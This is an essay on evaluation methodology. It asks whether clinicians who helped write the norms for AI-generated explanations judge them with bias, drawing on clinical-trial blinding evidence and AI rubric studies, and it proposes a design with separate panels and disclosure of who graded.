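In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) pooled such trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. For example, if assessors who didn't know the treatment put the treated group's odds of a bad outcome at 0.80 times the comparison group's, those who knew would put them at about 0.51 times. The confidence interval for the 36% figure is wide, from 4% to 57%.

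In *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later extended the analysis to 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found an exaggeration of about 29%. The exaggeration was larger in non-drug trials and in industry-funded trials. A developer's test of its own explanations is loosely analogous to both.

Comparisons between different trials, however, have found little evidence of bias. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that results hardly differed between trials that blinded their assessors and trials that didn't, or didn't say (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13). A large study of this type, led by Moustgaard (2020), also found no apparent exaggeration. But *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out that trials that don't blind their assessors may differ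 from the others in many ways, and these differences can hide a bias. Moustgaard adds that trial reports often describe blinding too poorly for anyone to sort the trials reliably.

Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids most of this, so the 29% and 36% deserve more weight. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also rates the same-patient evidence as moderate certainty and the evidence from different trials as low. The same-patient figures may still be somewhat high if researchers mainly use two assessors when they expect a bias.

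A developer can't dismiss rater capture by showing that its co-designers usually agree with outsiders. In the 2012 analysis, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of judgements, and misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients was enough to produce the exaggeration. Suppose 20 of 100 patients recover with the treatment and 20 of 100 without it. If an assessor misjudges three patients in each group, always in the treatment's favour, the counts become 23 and 17, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 1.46.

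The bias may also depend on the question. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found the same estimates of harm whether or not the assessors knew the treatment (a ratio of 1.00, from 0.94 to 1.07). This again compares different trials, so it could have missed a bias. If the result is right, hope may distort overall judgements of success more than lists of what went wrong, which would be a reason to ask co-designers to list errors instead of giving ratings.

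Most assessors in these trials probably hadn't invented the treatment. Experts who helped write the norms have more reason to favour the new explanations, and there is usually no objective measure, like a blood test or X-ray, to check their judgement against. But the trials measure the effect of knowing which treatment was given, and a developer can at least try to hide which explanations are new. The trials therefore support blinding the comparison more directly than they support excluding the people who wrote the norms.

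### Allegiance, fees and home-made origami

Psychotherapy researchers often test a therapy that they developed or practise themselves. In a 2013 overview of 30 meta-analyses, Thomas Munder and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and how well it did, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. (Lester Luborsky and colleagues had reported 0.85 in 1999, but from only 29 comparisons.)

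Some of that correlation may not come from bias, since a therapist who sees a treatment work will tend to become loyal to it. Much of the rest may come from how loyal researchers design their studies, not how they rate the results. They can train the therapists on one side better or choose a weak alternative for comparison. So the 0.26 is a poor estimate of how much co-designers would inflate their ratings. But it is a reason to worry about the whole evaluation, because a developer's team also chooses the questions and the old explanations that the new ones have to beat.

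The evidence on pay is closer to the case of co-designers. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk instruments with established scoring rules. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Nothing else differed between the groups, yet those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. However, these experts knew which score each client wanted, whereas a doctor who can't tell which explanation is new doesn't know which answer would please the developer.

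In a 2012 study of the "IKEA effect", Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had people fold origami and bid for the results. Participants offered an average of 23 cents for their own origami, which other people valued at 5 cents. In another experiment, people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid 63% more for it than people who received the same box ready-made. This shows that attachment can form within minutes. But the study is probably the least useful evidence for estimating the size of the bias, because bidding a few cents for one's own paper crane is very different from judging a model's text that follows a norm several colleagues wrote. A doctor who helped write the norms might even be harsher than a stranger when the model gets a favourite norm slightly wrong.

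### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Developers often respond to worries about bias by reporting how closely their evaluators agree. Evaluators who learned the same criteria can agree closely even if those criteria are bad.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* shows that evaluators need to share only a little to agree much more closely. Agreement among the LLM judges rose from 0.24 to 0.62 once they all had the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), although each still wrote its own criteria under them. The paper describes this as restoring 62% of the agreement, because the rise is about 62% of the final figure. Sharing the full rubric did not raise agreement any further on average.

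Shared criteria were enough to raise agreement among language models, which have no pay or past arguments to protect, so pride and pay can't explain the result. Some of the low agreement without shared headings is unsurprising, because one judge may be scoring suspense while another scores grammar. This supports the same conclusion, since a common rubric makes evaluators measure the same thing but doesn't show that it is the right thing to measure.

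The paper includes an example of judges agreeing and being wrong. Asked to evaluate a pitch for a tutoring company in China, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. Neither score accounted for China's 2021 ban on that kind of business. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed much less, but at least two of them were closer to the truth.

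The experiment on shared headings covered only two models' writing and included no human scores, so it can't show which set of ratings was more accurate overall, or whether human experts would respond as strongly to five headings. Still, a developer that trains independent experts in the co-designers' criteria should expect them to agree more with the co-designers afterwards, and shouldn't count the increase as confirmation.

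### What AI projects do now

*RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is fairly typical, and more open than many papers about who did what. It presents a rubric for risks in AI answers to people who care for relatives with dementia. The rubric's 29 yes-or-no questions cover problems such as ignoring a carer's distress or sounding too certain. The team developed the rubric from AI answers to 152 questions about caring, 65 of which the clinician co-authors had curated. These clinicians also helped test successive drafts and reviewed the result.

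GPT-5-nano applies the rubric. To validate it, several groups looked at its verdicts on a set of 150 answers, or part of the set, and said whether they were appropriate:

| Who checked the verdicts | Agreed with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|
| Three co-authors, separately | 91% |
| The same three, deciding together | 89% |
| Two outside researchers | 88% |
| Two clinician co-authors | 95% |

The clinicians who had shaped the rubric agreed most often with GPT-5-nano's verdicts. The differences are small and these clinicians may have known more, so the result isn't evidence that their involvement biased them. The outside raters had backgrounds in language models and human-computer interaction, and the paper describes no check by clinicians from outside the project, so the effects of involvement and expertise can't be separated. All the raters also saw GPT-5-nano's verdict before judging it, which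 makes it easier to agree than if they had graded from scratch.

The main result has a similar weakness. GPT-5-nano marked each answer and recommended changes, the original model rewrote the answer using those notes, and GPT-5-nano marked it again. GPT-4o-mini's average risk score fell by 97%, but the answers evidently improved less than the scores did. Clinicians who compared 50 pairs of original and revised answers described "modest yet consistent improvements" in empathy and in acknowledging distress. They also found new errors, including a reference to a "sunshine list" that would get a patient more privileges at a care facility but may not exist.

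Some projects check the quality of experts' rubrics against the same experts' judgments, which is circular. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for a tool that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes and then wrote criteria. The researchers accepted the rubric only if an automated scorer, using it three times, scored that clinician's best note above the worst every time. Of the 5,797 rubrics clinicians created, 3,060 passed and the study used 1,646. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points out of 100.

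This is a sensible way to check that a rubric reflects its author's opinion, but Shah and colleagues discarded any rubric that failed to reproduce that opinion, so a wide gap was almost guaranteed. A better test is to compare each rubric with the one a second clinician wrote separately for the same case. In the later experiments, the paired rubrics' rankings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.43 (Kendall's tau), which means they put a random pair of notes in the same order about 70% of the time, ignoring ties. They disagreed partly because most notes were by then scoring near the maximum. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the tool.

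Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *FinProBench*, which compared financial documents by human professionals with the work of AI agents. One set of rubrics drew on the same human documents it was used to grade, and Wang and colleagues call a human win under those rubrics "close to tautological". For the main result, they used rubrics based on other professionals' documents. The humans still came first, but narrowly (73.7 points against 70.3 for the best agent), and the confidence intervals overlap.

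### The case for keeping co-designers

The people who wrote a criterion know what it means. An outside doctor who reads "state the main uncertainty" may accept any hedge, while the two doctors who wrote it remember which sentence they wanted and why. This may be why Goel and colleagues' clinicians agreed more with the verdicts. Excluding co-designers to avoid bias can therefore leave the judging to people who don't know what the criteria mean.

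Criteria also change as people grade. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners using a tool that helps people write automated checks for a language model's output. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. They added new criteria, reinterpreted old ones, and sometimes wanted to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that some criteria depend on the outputs people see, so nobody could write them all in advance.

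Goel and colleagues also found ambiguities and overlaps in their rubric when they tried it on real answers, and then fixed them. Such changes are necessary, and the people who wrote the rubric are best placed to make them. The clinicians in the Norwegian cerebral palsy project likewise discovered what they wanted from an explanation only after seeing predictions.

But drift in the criteria can also hide bias toward the model. Suppose the new model never tells people where to go in the evening. The two doctors thought this information was important in the first workshop, but after reading 50 explanations they otherwise liked, they decide it is optional. They may have learned something about what patients need, or they may have adjusted the criteria to fit a model they like. If the same people revise the criteria and judge the explanations, nobody can tell which happened.

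Experts should be free to change their criteria as they work through one set of questions, but the resulting norms should be tested on a different set, just as machine learning researchers keep test data out of training.

### Separating authors from judges

A developer with enough money and time could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit more experts than the workshops need. Assign half at random to write the norms and keep the other half for the evaluation.
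2. Let the co-designers revise the criteria on practice questions for as long as they like. Then fix the criteria, their weights, the main comparison and the result that would count as success.
3. Have someone outside the project choose new questions. Collect answers from the old and new models, remove the labels and shuffle the order.
4. Ask the independent experts which explanation in each pair is better before they see any criteria. Afterwards, have them mark both against the rubric and guess which one is new.
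5. Test both versions on readers who don't know which is which, using outcomes like those in the earlier experiments.
6. Have the co-designers judge the same pairs, report their results separately, and ask them to list every place where the model missed what they meant.

Assigning the experts at random matters because doctors who volunteer for a workshop may already like the developer's approach. If the developer compared volunteers with doctors who had no part in it, it couldn't tell whether the workshop had changed anyone's mind. The experts should know beforehand that they will all receive the same fee whatever they conclude.

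The choice in step 4 comes before the criteria because the criteria would influence what the experts value. If the experts often prefer the old explanation even though the new one meets more criteria, the criteria are probably missing something.

The raters' guesses test whether the blinding worked. If an explanation always opens with an action and a deadline, a co-designer will recognise it at once, even without a label. Raters who can't tell the versions apart should guess correctly about half the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the blinding failed, though an independent expert who recognises the new version still has less reason than a co-designer to favour it. Readers need blinding too. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites evidence that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations in their own reports.

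Independent experts can also review the criteria themselves. The content validity ratio, an old tool from educational and workplace testing, takes a panel of $N$ experts and counts how many ($n_e$) consider a criterion essential:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

A criterion's content validity ratio runs from −1, when nobody on a panel considers it essential, to 1, when everybody does. If four out of five doctors call "says where to get a scan tonight" essential, its ratio is 0.6. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to expert-written rubrics. In 10 of 48, the panel tended to consider the more heavily weighted criteria less essential. The panel consisted of five personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so real experts might have agreed with the rubrics' weights. A developer that has already recruited independent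 experts can ask them which criteria are essential instead of simulating a panel.

Separating the roles has precedents in research on LLM judges. *Learning to Judge* (2026) has models write evaluation criteria in one stage and apply them in another, so that researchers can examine the two abilities separately.

A small company that can't afford two panels could have one group of doctors write the norms for symptoms and another write the norms for medicines, then have each group judge the other's. The doctors would still share an employer and perhaps some habits, but none of them would judge their own work. If that isn't possible, judgements from the doctors who wrote the norms are better than none, as long as the developer says who made them.

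Experts who took no part in the workshops can still be biased. They may have trained with a co-designer or hope for the next contract. They can also share the blind spots of their whole profession, which is why the design includes readers as well as a second panel.

### A worked example

Suppose ten co-designers and ten independent experts each compare 20 pairs of explanations, for 200 comparisons per group. The co-designers prefer the new explanation 78% of the time and the independent experts 58%.

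The gap is 20 percentage points. If all the comparisons were independent, its 95% margin of error would be:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.09$$

But they aren't independent, because each person makes 20 of them. A doctor who likes short explanations will favour the shorter one again and again, so the twentieth choice adds less information than the first. If each person makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between two choices by the same person is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is 2.9, and the margins grow by its square root, about 1.7:

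| | Preferred the new explanation | 95% interval, ignoring repeats | 95% interval, allowing for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-designers | 78% | 72% to 84% | 68% to 88% |
| Independent experts | 58% | 51% to 65% | 46% to 70% |
| Gap | 20 points | 11 to 29 | 5 to 35 |

The two groups probably differ, but the gap could be anywhere from small to very large. With five people per group making 40 comparisons each, the lower end of the interval for that gap would drop to about zero.

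The choice of judges also changes the conclusion. A developer that asked only its co-designers would report a clear success. But the independent experts' interval includes 50%, so their judgments suggest the new explanations may be no better than the old ones.

The co-designers may see improvements that others overlook, so the gap isn't necessarily bias. To find out, the developer could have a third group of experts, who attended no workshops, read the finished criteria before comparing the explanations. If they preferred the new explanations 70% of the time, about 12 points of the 20-point gap would seem to come from knowing the criteria and the other 8 from pride, pay or something else about the workshops. With 200 comparisons, though, 8 points could easily be chance. The 12 points might be legitimate if the criteria had taught the third group to notice a harmful omission, but only the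 reader test can show whether the omission harms readers.

Evidence from clinical trials suggests that a real gap might be much smaller than the one in this example. Knowledge of the treatment exaggerated odds ratios by about 29%. As a rough translation, the same distortion would turn the independent experts' 58% into 66%, a gap of 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the developer would need about 570 independent comparisons per group, or about 1,700 if each person makes 20 and their choices are correlated as above. So a developer that runs 200 comparisons and finds no significant gap hasn't shown that its co-designers are unbiased. Keeping them out of the headline result is easier than proving that they could safely stay in.

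### Saying who graded

Readers of an evaluation can adjust for rater capture only if they know who the raters were. Medicine has long struggled with this, and *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* documents the problem.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing AI has to a reporting standard, though it covers a very different kind of test. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Several of the criteria would suit tests of explanations equally well. A report should state who wrote the rubric, their qualifications and affiliations, and what part the developer played if it shared the work. It should also state how many people graded, how the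 developer recruited and trained them, whether they were blinded, how they settled disagreements and how well they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should say whether anyone compared it with human graders.

The grading criteria in STREAM ask who wrote the rubric and who applied it, but not whether they were the same people. Evaluations of explanations should add that question. For the example above, the answer might read:

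The headline result excludes the ten clinicians who helped write the norms. Ten others, assigned at random from the same pool, each compared 20 pairs of explanations without labels. They correctly guessed which explanation was new 61% of the time and preferred the new one in 58% of comparisons (95% interval 46% to 70%). The clinicians who helped write the norms preferred it in 78%.

The statement takes five sentences, and a reader who sees both percentages can decide how much to trust each.

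Disclosure also guards against what critics call participation-washing. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, trace the criticism to Mona Sloane and colleagues, who argue that participation can benefit designers at the participants' expense and create an appearance of consent to undemocratic decisions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outside participants. The projects' researchers usually recruited the participants themselves and left many details of the recruitment unrecorded. If a developer chooses friendly doctors, adopts some of their suggestions and then quotes their approval, the same doctors have endorsed both the norms and the results.

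But removing co-designers from the evaluation could be a form of participation-washing too. The company would use their names and ideas without giving them a say in whether the model met their norms. sarin and Bao make a related complaint about crowdsourced ratings, which let people vote between two responses but not discuss them or dissent. To reduce this problem, a developer's contract with co-designers should give them the right to publish their objections. If the model writes "this could be serious" where the two doctors had asked for "only the scan can show whether this is a clot", the doctors are the people most likely to notice.
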